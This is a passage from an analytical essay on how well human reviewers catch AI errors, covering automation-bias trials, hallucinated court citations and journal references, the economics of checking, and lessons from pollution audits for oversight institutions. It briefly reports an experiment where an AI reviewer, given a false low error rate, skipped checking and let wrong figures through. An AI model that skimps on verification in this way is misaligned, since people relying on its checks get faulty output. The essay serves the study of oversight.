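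*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people remained about as good at telling them from other things, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. Professional experience didn't clearly protect people from this effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

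Applying this to AI calls for caution. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean some weaker results went unpublished. The effect was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and most people who review AI outputs get no such feedback. Reading a report is also a different task from searching a picture. We need separate evidence on how often reviewers catch AI errors in practice.

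The effect is also unlikely to cancel out the benefit of a much better model. Suppose the error rate in setting A falls from 2% to 0.2%. If detection stays at 70%, about 74 errors get through, compared with 737 before. If detection drops to 50%, about 110 do. Even if the reviewers stopped checking altogether, only 200 would get through. In setting A, if the new model's error rate is less than 37% of the old one's, fewer errors get through without any reviewers than got through before with them.

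The danger is greater when the model improves only a little and people check much less.

### When checking isn't worth the trouble

This can happen even when reviewers behave sensibly. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert who asks an AI system whether to go ahead with something risky, such as a doctor considering surgery. If the system recommends going ahead, the expert can verify the advice, which takes mostly time and effort. Verification exposes a hallucination (advice based on false information) only some of the time.

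The doctor verifies the system's recommendations only when its reliability is intermediate. If the system is very unreliable, the doctor ignores its recommendation, and if it is very reliable, the doctor follows the recommendation without checking. With the values from one of De Chiara and colleagues' examples, where verification exposes 80% of hallucinations, a doctor who is liable for any harm stops checking once the system is reliable about 89% of the time. Improving reliability from 88% to 90% would then roughly quadruple the number of hallucinated recommendations for surgery that the doctor follows.

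De Chiara and colleagues consider this efficient, because a doctor who bears the full cost of mistakes stops only when further checking would cost more than the harm it prevents. But if the developer is liable instead, the doctor in the same example never checks. Either way, a safety case that still assumes 80% detection is wrong.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reaches a related result for people who can choose how long to spend checking. In the main example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it gets out. Checking is then worthwhile only if the model is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that threshold, a worker who judges these times correctly lets through about 850 errors per 100,000 outputs, whatever the model's exact error rate. With an error rate of 2%, the worker checks for long enough to catch about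 58% of errors. If a better model lowers the error rate to 1%, the worker saves time by checking less and catches about 15%, so just as many errors get through.

This exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find errors. Much weaker assumptions support the simpler prediction that reviewers who trust a model too much will check less and miss more errors. Lijo tested this prediction with an AI reviewer of financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. The experiment involved only one AI model, which had explicit instructions about the cost of checking, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

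Yin and colleagues prove that if an employer pays reviewers only for accuracy, the pay needed to keep them trying grows without limit as the model's errors become rare. With a fixed reward for each correct answer, the minimum pay rises about tenfold when the error rate falls to a tenth. They assume that workers care only about money and effort. Most nurses care about more than that, but few hospitals would want to rely entirely on goodwill. Yin and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the outputs and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. The reward for careful checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the model makes.

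### Severity, learning and false alarms

The formula counts every serious error equally, although one might delay a payment by a week and another might kill someone. A better version would treat each kind of error separately. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 errors in setting A are life-threatening and that reviewers notice only 30% of those. About 73 would get through, compared with 37 at the average detection rate, but the total number of serious errors that get through would barely change.

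It also treats the model and the reviewers as fixed, but reviewers learn which errors a model tends to make, and developers can fix the errors that customers report. However, this works best where checking is already good. Reviewers in setting A notice 1,330 of its 2,000 errors, while those in setting B notice 200. Dividing the noticed errors by the number of outputs makes the model appear to be wrong 1.3% of the time in setting A and 0.2% of the time in setting B. A developer who relied on these reports would worry more about setting A, even though checking is worse in setting B.

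False alarms are missing too. In setting A, reviewers examine about 93,100 outputs with no serious errors. If they mistakenly stop 1% of these, they hold up 931 good outputs a month, more than the number of errors that get through. In a benefits office, each one could delay a family's payment. False alarms also take time that reviewers could spend on real errors. In the food-benefit simulation, one in five of the AI's flags was false, and a caseworker had to look at every one.

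### When checking hardly matters

If the model makes very few errors, it doesn't matter much who checks its work. With an error rate of one in 100,000, the model would make one serious error a month, and the difference between settings A and B would be about one uncaught error every two months. That difference would be negligible for most office work, but not where a single error could cause a catastrophe.

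Checking also matters less when mistakes are easy to undo. If an error in Lijo's example took one hour to deal with instead of ten, checking would be worthwhile only if the model was wrong more than 10% of the time, so a model with a 2% error rate could reasonably work unchecked. This assumes that somebody eventually discovers the error. A wrongly refused benefit is easy to reverse in principle, but not if the applicant never learns that the refusal was a mistake.

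Someone also has to establish that the error rate is low. Lijo calculates that showing with 95% confidence that a model is wrong less than 0.85% of the time takes about 350 consecutive outputs without an error. By the same method, showing that it is wrong less than once in 100,000 outputs would take about 300,000, and a competent reviewer would have to check them all.

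## How often do human reviewers catch AI errors?

The detection rates of 70% and 50% in settings A and B are hypothetical. To measure a real one, researchers have to know how many errors a reviewer could have noticed, which is easiest when they plant the errors themselves. They have done this mostly with doctors. Courts and scientific journals provide evidence from everyday work, but it is harder to tell how many errors people missed there. Most of the reviewers in this evidence are trained professionals, so a lack of skill or staff doesn't explain the low rates.

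### Doctors who see the AI's answer first

People who work with automated systems tend to accept their recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them, which is called automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medical software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.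 About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors with unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors who received flawed advice in half their cases. If the second group did as well as the first when the advice was sound, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), or about 54% using the trial's statistically adjusted difference.

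This isn't quite a detection rate, because some doctors never looked at the flawed advice and others might have got the case wrong without help. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. Still, errors often got past these doctors, even though they had more training in the weaknesses of language models than most people who use them at work.

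An earlier mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

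The run of ten correct suggestions may have made the radiologists more trusting, but a real product that is nearly always right would have the same effect for longer.

Experience helped in that study but did not solve the problem. Training also seemed to protect doctors in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging that compared two levels of training. However, only about 20 residents (doctors training in a specialty) took part, and they read written descriptions instead of images.

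### Doctors who decide first

Doctors did considerably better in an experiment reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of two treatments for each. After choosing, the doctor saw an AI recommendation, which the researchers had written. Two of the six recommendations were for dangerously high or low doses.

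The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where they asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led someone to reject the dose. After some of the unsafe recommendations, the "nurse" tried to change the doctor's mind but succeeded only 5% of the time.

Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The doctors had already chosen a dose, so a wildly different one stood out. They were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively, on new patients. Errors were also common, since a third of the recommendations were unsafe. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that they counted only extreme doses as unsafe, which may have inflated the result. A recommended dose that was 20% too high would be harder to catch.

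The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of this was reasonable disagreement, because nobody knows the ideal doses for sepsis. If only 2% of recommendations were unsafe, as in setting A, and the doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones out of every 1,000. A busy ward probably wouldn't tolerate that for long, and staff who learned to let more recommendations through would also miss more of the unsafe ones.

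### Invented citations in court

Lawyers sometimes miss AI-generated citations of cases that don't exist, even though they can look the cases up, they have a professional duty to do so, and judges have been punishing those who don't since 2023. By 23 November 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 court cases involving hallucinated material, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

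Most of these cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Those people often can't pay for legal databases and may not know that AI invents cases, so their mistakes are weak evidence about competent reviewers. In a separate British collection of 100 confirmed or suspected cases, 64% are listed under people representing themselves and 18% under lawyers and law-firm teams (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

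Some of the lawyers who miss AI errors work at firms with plenty of money and staff. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in New York for a motion with around three dozen errors, some of them AI hallucinations. The Star's *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports that the firm trains its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". They must complete two training modules before they can use AI tools, and the firm tracks completion.

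According to the firm's letter, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the people preparing the motion did not follow the firm's AI policy. The firm's general citation review also missed both the invented citations and other errors that seem to have been at least partly human. It's unclear whether the reviewers looked at the false citations and accepted them or never looked them up. They may have been short of time, since Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) describes the document as an emergency motion.

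Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, the firm on the other side, found the problem. Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look for mistakes, unlike most people who check AI output, but they still miss some. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* gives two examples from June 2026. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, roughly half the cases cited in a brief either didn't exist or were attributed to the wrong court. The judges discovered this themselves and asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases in an appeal brief. The city's lawyer had read the brief but concentrated on the part that concerned the city.

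A reviewer can also catch an error and still fail to stop it. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found the invented legal authorities in an AI draft and prepared a corrected version, but the court received the uncorrected one.

### Why counts of caught errors don't give a detection rate

Charlotin's database counts some of the errors that somebody caught, but calculating a detection rate also requires the total number of errors. The database would look the same whether courts had noticed nine in ten filings with hallucinated material and missed about 260, or noticed one in ten and missed about 21,000.

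The cases in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, are also an unusual selection. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions where AI use was only alleged. It omits invented cases that a lawyer deleted before filing and those that nobody noticed, which leaves errors that the first reviewer missed and a later one caught.

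This makes trends hard to interpret. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and stood at 117 more than halfway through the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and tells Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Charlotin may well be right, but the number would also fall if lawyers caught more errors before filing or if the remaining errors became harder to spot.

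*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) provides some evidence of that last change. It quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. To catch a false quotation, a reader has to read the real case, not just confirm that it exists.

The error rate has not fallen steadily either. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that were invented or mismatched fell from about 25% in the earliest models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The later models also cited more cases in each document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. Models newer than GPT-5.1 may make fewer errors.

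### References that passed peer review

Evidence from scientific publishing comes closer to showing how often human reviewers catch AI errors, because anyone with the right software can look up every reference in a published paper.

The AI-detection company GPTZero checked the references in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 invented references in 53 papers. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026). Some of the invented references should have been easy to spot, including one whose author was listed as "Firstname Lastname".

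That figure covers only the errors reviewers missed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to a catch rate by comparing 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted online before a journal publishes them) with their published versions. All the preprints had references that matched no known publication. The paper estimates that 85.3% of these hallucinated references were still in the published versions, which means authors, reviewers and editors together had removed only about 15%.

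Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past the moderators of arXiv, a large preprint site. Moderators there don't systematically check references, and they probably rejected many of the papers containing the rest for other reasons.

The 15% figure leaves out papers that journals rejected, including any rejected for invented references, so publishers may stop many more of these references than it suggests. In Naddaf and Quill (2026), *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, the head of a company that screens references says that its tool flags about ten times as many suspect citations in submissions as in published work. We can't conclude from this that publishers remove nine out of ten, because the comparison is between different sets of papers and some flags are false alarms. When journalists at *Nature* checked the 100 most suspicious publications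 from a sample of about 4,000, they found at least one invalid reference in 65, while in 22 the references led to real publications.

Auditors don't agree on how many invented references reach print. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit, published in *The Lancet*, which found that the share of biomedical papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Across the whole period, the audit found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about 0.004%, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references were invented in August 2025, in a sample from much the same archive. Part of the gap comes from the different periods and part from the method, because Zhao and colleagues measure how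 far unmatched references have risen above their earlier level and don't confirm each one. Any detection rate based on these totals is therefore uncertain.

Experts seem to miss invented references mainly because they don't look them up. The researchers who conducted the *Lancet* audit say that reference checking is not standard in peer review, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which found invented references in papers accepted at leading language technology conferences, points to reviewers' heavy workloads and lack of time.

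Spot-checking a few references wouldn't help much, because 92% of the NeurIPS papers with invented references had only one or two. If a paper has 50 references, one of them invented, and four reviewers each look up five at random, the chance that at least one reviewer looks up the invented one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

Editors who look for fake references find them. One journal editor told Naddaf and Quill about rejecting a quarter of roughly 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, after software flagged suspicious ones for a manual check. So the low figures from peer review mostly reflect how little of each paper people examine, and are weaker evidence of what an expert would notice on a careful look.

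Newsrooms are harder to judge because researchers have tested doctors with planted AI errors far more often than news editors or fact-checkers. A reference is easier to check than most of what appears in a news story, such as a quotation from a private interview. If experts let invented references through in a field with good databases and several layers of review, it would be optimistic to assume that editors on a deadline do better.

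### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that oversight policies give people a job they can't do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and compared what they expect of people with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The policies generally assume that a person can tell when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it. Green finds that people do this badly. They follow bad advice and overrule good advice, and explanations of how the algorithm reached its answer don't reliably help. (Green also argues that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, which would be a problem even where reviewers catch some errors.)

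Much of Green's evidence comes from older systems, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Newer trials with language models and medical images mostly support Green's argument. Even the intensive care doctors, who did best, overruled 29% of safe recommendations. But they stopped 83% of the unsafe ones, which suggests that human review can work to some extent.

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers Who Will Own the Failure*, an opinion article on the European Commission's Futurium website, goes further than Green. It treats the Sullivan & Cromwell filing as conclusive proof that no review process built on human cognition can catch AI errors. One failure can't prove that, because it doesn't show how many invented citations the firm's lawyers had caught in other documents, and because human lawyers reading a motion exposed this failure.

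Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that its planned human oversight works, and that the public should be able to review that evidence. A safety case that relies on human reviewers could meet the same standard. The best reply to Green is therefore to show which ways of organising reviewers' work help them catch more errors, and how many more.

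### Ways of raising detection

Reviewers may catch more errors if they reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. The intensive care doctors did this and caught most of the errors, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion alongside the image and missed most of them. We can't attribute the whole difference to timing, because the two experiments differed in many other ways and the unsafe doses were especially extreme. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a diagnostic system on this idea and tested it in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assess the case separately, and the AI then writes a synthesis of the two assessments.

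The drawback is that a doctor who works out the answer first has done the whole job, so the AI improves the decision without saving time. A hospital that bought the system to save time will be tempted to drop this step.

Reviewers can also check a document against another source. Hopkins describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried the name and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies between the two. Reading the first transcript more carefully would probably not have revealed them. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Giving reviewers a link to the right page of a source may therefore help more than reminding them to be careful.

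Another approach is to flag the outputs that most need attention. For ICLR 2026, another major AI conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to check. But this depends on accurate flags. Liu and colleagues planted citation errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The best system, which used GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Judging from its overall score, about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Stronger models released since then would probably do better.

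Flags based on the model's own uncertainty won't mark mistakes the model is confident about. Explanations are not a dependable substitute, since according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong answers more.

Reviewers also need enough time. Liu and colleagues document lawyers who filed invented citations and told judges they were too busy to check them. The intensive care doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, but they had about seven minutes for each patient and could take longer. A hospital that gave them ninety seconds should not expect the same rate.

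Supporters of human review can also point out that people and AI sometimes do better together than apart. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists who worked with AMIE identified most of the hallucinations, made fewer errors overall than those who worked without it, and produced assessments that evaluators preferred. The trial didn't test AMIE alone, so it doesn't show that cardiologists using AMIE did better than AMIE would have done by itself.

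*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. A person can catch some of a stronger model's errors but also overrule it when it is right. As models improve, the AI may more often be the stronger of the two.

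### Detection rates a safety case could defend

The studies measure somewhat different things, so the last column below is only a rough guide to detection.

| Evidence | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues, intensive care | Doctors decided first, had enough time and faced extreme errors | Stopped 83% of unsafe doses, or 92% including requests for a senior opinion |
| Trial in Pakistan, diagnosis | Doctors with AI training could consult the advice or ignore it | Correct in roughly 54–62% of cases with flawed advice |
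| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Radiologists saw the suggestion with the image | Correct in 20–46% of cases with a wrong suggestion, depending on experience |
| Zhao and colleagues, journals | Checking references was not a standard task | About 15% of invented references removed |

A developer with no measurements from the people who will do the checking can defensibly assume that trained reviewers catch about 20% to 60% of errors when they see the AI's answer before forming a view. The lower end applies to less experienced reviewers and errors that take judgement to recognise, and the upper end to experienced reviewers who know how the model tends to fail. For errors that reviewers have not been specifically told to look for, such as invented references in peer review, the developer should assume a rate below 20%.

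Assuming that reviewers catch 60% to 85% of AI errors is defensible under stricter conditions. Reviewers would have to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's output, or check the output against an independent source. The errors would have to stand out or be easy to look up. Reviewers would also need a limited workload and a senior colleague to consult when unsure. The safety case should also state the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects every output catches every error.

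These ranges are a judgement based on a handful of small studies. After the trust-building cases in the medical experiments, between 30% and 50% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Where errors are much rarer, the low-prevalence effect is a reason to choose a figure nearer the bottom of the range.

None of the studies supports the earlier example's safety case, which assumed that people downstream would stop 95% of errors. Reviewers would have to notice 95% of errors even if they examined every output and corrected every error they noticed. At 85% detection, setting A would let through about 466 errors a month, while the safety case allows 100.

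To claim more than 85%, a developer would need results from the actual reviewers, working at their normal pace on the kinds of error the model makes. It would also need to measure again when those errors change. A law firm that tested how well its staff caught invented cases in 2024 would have learned little about how many false quotations they would catch in 2026.

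## What makes a public institution able to check and enforce?

Most of the doctors and lawyers who missed AI errors had the training to catch them. A public body with trained reviewers can fail to prevent harm in more ways, because staff may not turn up, may look in the wrong places, or may write what they were paid to write. Researchers on state capability have studied these failures, mostly in tasks unrelated to AI, such as issuing licences and measuring pollution.

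Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017), in *Building State Capability*, describe a study of driving licences in Delhi. On paper, applicants have to prove their age and identity, show that they can see well enough, and pass a road test. But 70% of successful applicants had hired a tout, a fixer who deals with the licensing office for them. Only 12% of the people who hired touts took the road test. Nearly all the other applicants took it, and two-thirds of them failed. The researchers then gave their own driving test to people who had got licences through touts, and two-thirds of them failed.

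Andrews and colleagues divide a policy into four parts: a rule that links facts to actions (if the applicant can drive, issue a licence), a process for establishing the facts, an objective (fewer deaths on the road), and a theory of why the rule serves the objective. Delhi's licensing rule was fine, but its fact-finding process had broken down. An official's check of an AI recommendation before acting on it is also part of the fact-finding process.

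Officials act on the facts recorded in the file, which Andrews and colleagues call administrative facts, and these can be false. For example, a note may record that a clinician reviewed an AI-written order when the clinician only clicked a button. *Building State Capability* therefore defines an organisation's capability by whether its staff take the actions that promote its objectives, not by whether they follow the rules. A reviewer who opens every AI draft without reading any may comply with a rule on review but does nothing for its purpose.

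### One rule in 159 countries

Capability is easiest to see where every country has the same policy. In *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014) posted ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of its five largest cities. The addresses combined real cities and postcodes with invented businesses and streets. Each envelope had a US return address and a request to send the letter back if undeliverable.

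All 159 countries belong to a postal convention that requires them to return such letters within a month, at the sending country's expense. Returning a letter was simple, nobody had a political reason to keep it, and nobody could demand a bribe, because the sender wasn't there to pay one.

Of the letters, 35% came back within three months and 59% within about a year. High-income countries returned 85% of theirs and low-income countries 32%. Twenty-one countries returned all ten letters, and sixteen returned none.

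Equipment and technology explained about 30% of the variation in returned letters per postal worker. For example, post offices did better when the postcode database listed street names, because a machine could then spot the false address. Management seemed to matter too. Post offices did better in countries whose civil services hired people for their skills rather than their political connections. Higher public sector pay, relative to other jobs, made no clear difference. These are correlations, so they don't prove that changing how a country hires would increase the number of letters returned.

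### Why inspection is hard

Returning a letter is about as easy as public administration gets. To sort harder tasks from easier ones, Andrews and colleagues ask four questions:

- Does the task take many people or many transactions? A dozen or so people can set interest rates, but teaching children to read takes an army of teachers.
- Do staff have to use judgement, based on information that an outsider would struggle to verify? Nearly every child gets the same vaccinations, but a doctor has to treat chest pain differently from a sore knee.
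- Do staff provide a service or impose an obligation? Patients usually want the doctor to succeed, while a tax evader wants the auditor to fail.
- Is there a known method, or do staff have to invent one?

The answers give five types of task. Andrews and colleagues don't discuss AI, but their questions apply naturally to it, as the last column shows.

| Type of task | Example from health | Similar task in checking AI |
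|---|---|---|
| Policymaking, which takes few people | Requiring iodine in salt | Deciding which AI outputs a professional must review |
| Logistics: many transactions, little judgement | Vaccination | Looking up whether each cited court case exists |
| Services that need judgement | Treating patients | Judging whether an AI diagnosis fits the patient |
| Obligations that need judgement | Regulating private clinics | Finding out whether a hospital's doctors really review AI orders |
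| "Wicked hard": many transactions, judgement and no known method | Persuading people to live more healthily | Noticing that a model has slanted its advice over many months |

Inspection imposes obligations on people and requires judgement. Inspectors have to visit many sites and interpret what they find, and the people they inspect may hide things, threaten them or offer them money. The regulator also can't rely on those people to report poor work by its inspectors. A hospital can learn something about its doctors by surveying patients, but surveying polluters would be a poor way to find out whether pollution inspectors are strict enough.

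When a benefits office checks AI recommendations, a claimant may complain if the official misses a wrongly stopped payment, but has no reason to report a wrongly approved one. Judged by complaints, the office will therefore look better at catching overpayments than it is.

Whether an institution can catch an error depends as much on the kind of error as on the institution. A clerk or a simple program can check that a cited court case exists, but deciding whether a real case supports the argument takes judgement. The institution's job therefore gets harder as models invent fewer cases and misdescribe more real ones.

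Governments have done much better at some of these tasks than others. *Building capability by delivering results* credits them with "stunning progress" in expanding schooling and immunising children, where staff can follow a script. It also credits them with massive progress on policies that take little implementation, such as controlling inflation through stronger central banks. Requiring a signature on each AI output would make checking another scripted task, but the signature wouldn't prove that the checker had used judgement.

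### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have an environmental audit every year. A court introduced the system in 1996 because it thought government inspections were failing. Private auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the state regulator, but the plant chooses and pays its auditor.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and fresh certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and close a plant that failed to submit one. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking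 all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
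- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, that share fell by 80%, to about 6% of audits.

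*Building State Capability* also notes that many plants were much cleaner than their auditors had said in the old reports. An auditor who never measured anything could write down a plausible number just under the limit. That number was too low for some plants and too high for others.

The auditors' skills can't explain the improvement, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them. More training for auditors would not have addressed the problem.

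The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. They had good reason to, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The more honest reports would probably have mattered less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

Duflo and colleagues made the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. The researchers also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. But the same conflict of interest can arise outside pollution auditing. If a hospital hired a firm to certify that its doctors review AI-written orders, and could replace that firm the next year, the firm would have much the same incentives as an auditor under Gujarat's old system.

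The repeat readings are the easiest part to copy. A second reviewer could recheck a random sample of AI outputs that the first reviewer approved. Planting known errors, as Yin and colleagues suggest, would serve a similar purpose and also show how many errors the first reviewer missed.

Handing the job to private organisations doesn't remove the need for any of this. Andrews and colleagues describe an Indian rule that required all banks, public and private, to offer a cheap account with a low minimum balance. Researchers in Tamil Nadu sent people to banks to pose as customers. No bank mentioned the account unprompted, and when asked, only 10–25% admitted to having it. A duty to review AI outputs could fare just as badly if the customer responsible for the review would rather save the money.

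### More inspections, but no more of the worst polluters

Gujarat's regulator also had its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment, which doubled the inspection rate for some plants and required the regulator to choose at random which of them received the extra visits. Compliance rose only slightly.

The programme would have looked very successful if the regulator had reported only inspections and citations. In an earlier version of the paper (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014), plants in the programme were more than twice as likely to be inspected and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution rules. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the limit.

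The extra visits did little because inspectors already had some idea which plants polluted most. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Even so, the regulator knew too little about which plants were polluting, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

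Random assignment helped in the audit experiment because it stopped plants from choosing a lenient auditor, but it hurt in the inspection experiment because it stopped inspectors from using what they knew. AI review should probably combine the two approaches, with reviewers who know where a model tends to fail choosing most of the outputs they examine, and someone else drawing a smaller random sample to find what they miss. The institution under review should not choose the reviewers or the sample.

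### Staff, information and the power to act

Training staff, the usual remedy when a public agency performs badly, often misses the problem. Andrews and colleagues describe a study in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh in which researchers trained people to pose as patients with symptoms such as those of a heart attack. At public clinics, 58% of the fully trained doctors did none of four basic things for the supposed heart patients: give aspirin or nitroglycerine, record the heart's electrical activity, or refer the patient to a hospital.

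Some of those doctors also had private practices, and the researchers sent "patients" there too. Checklist completion was below 3% in the public clinics and 27% in the same doctors' private practices. The doctors had much the same knowledge in both places but used far less of it in the public clinics.

Intensive care doctors stopped most of the unsafe doses in a detection experiment on a simulated ward, but they might stop far fewer on an ordinary shift. A hospital should therefore test them during ordinary shifts, preferably without telling them which outputs are part of the test.

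Staff also have to be present, because guidance on reviewing AI outputs doesn't help if the reviewer is absent. A survey in India found 26% of teachers absent from school. A decade later, after much attention to the problem, the figure was still 23%.

Managers need information about results as well as activity. Brazil's labour inspectorate was supposed to make workplaces safer, but for years it tracked only inspectors' visits and citations. An agency that checks AI could make the same mistake by counting reviewed outputs without finding out how many errors remained. This would be especially easy to do because software records reviews automatically, while someone has to look for missed errors.

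Better records have limits, however. Andrews and colleagues distinguish between accounting, the formal record of what someone did, and an account, the explanation that person could honestly give colleagues for doing it. Accounting is nearly enough for delivering mail, because a record can show whether a parcel arrived. Where a task needs judgement, an organisation also depends on staff who would be ashamed to do it badly. Surgeons, for example, care what other surgeons think of them. Reviewers of AI outputs may have no professional peers whose opinions matter to them in this way, and if their managers mainly praise speed, they will probably learn to prioritise it.

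Finally, someone who finds a problem must have the power to correct it. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off. A junior official who spots an error in an AI recommendation may need the manager who bought the system to approve a correction. If the manager usually refuses, the official can catch most errors and still correct almost none, and may stop looking after a few refusals.

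### What the usual measures miss

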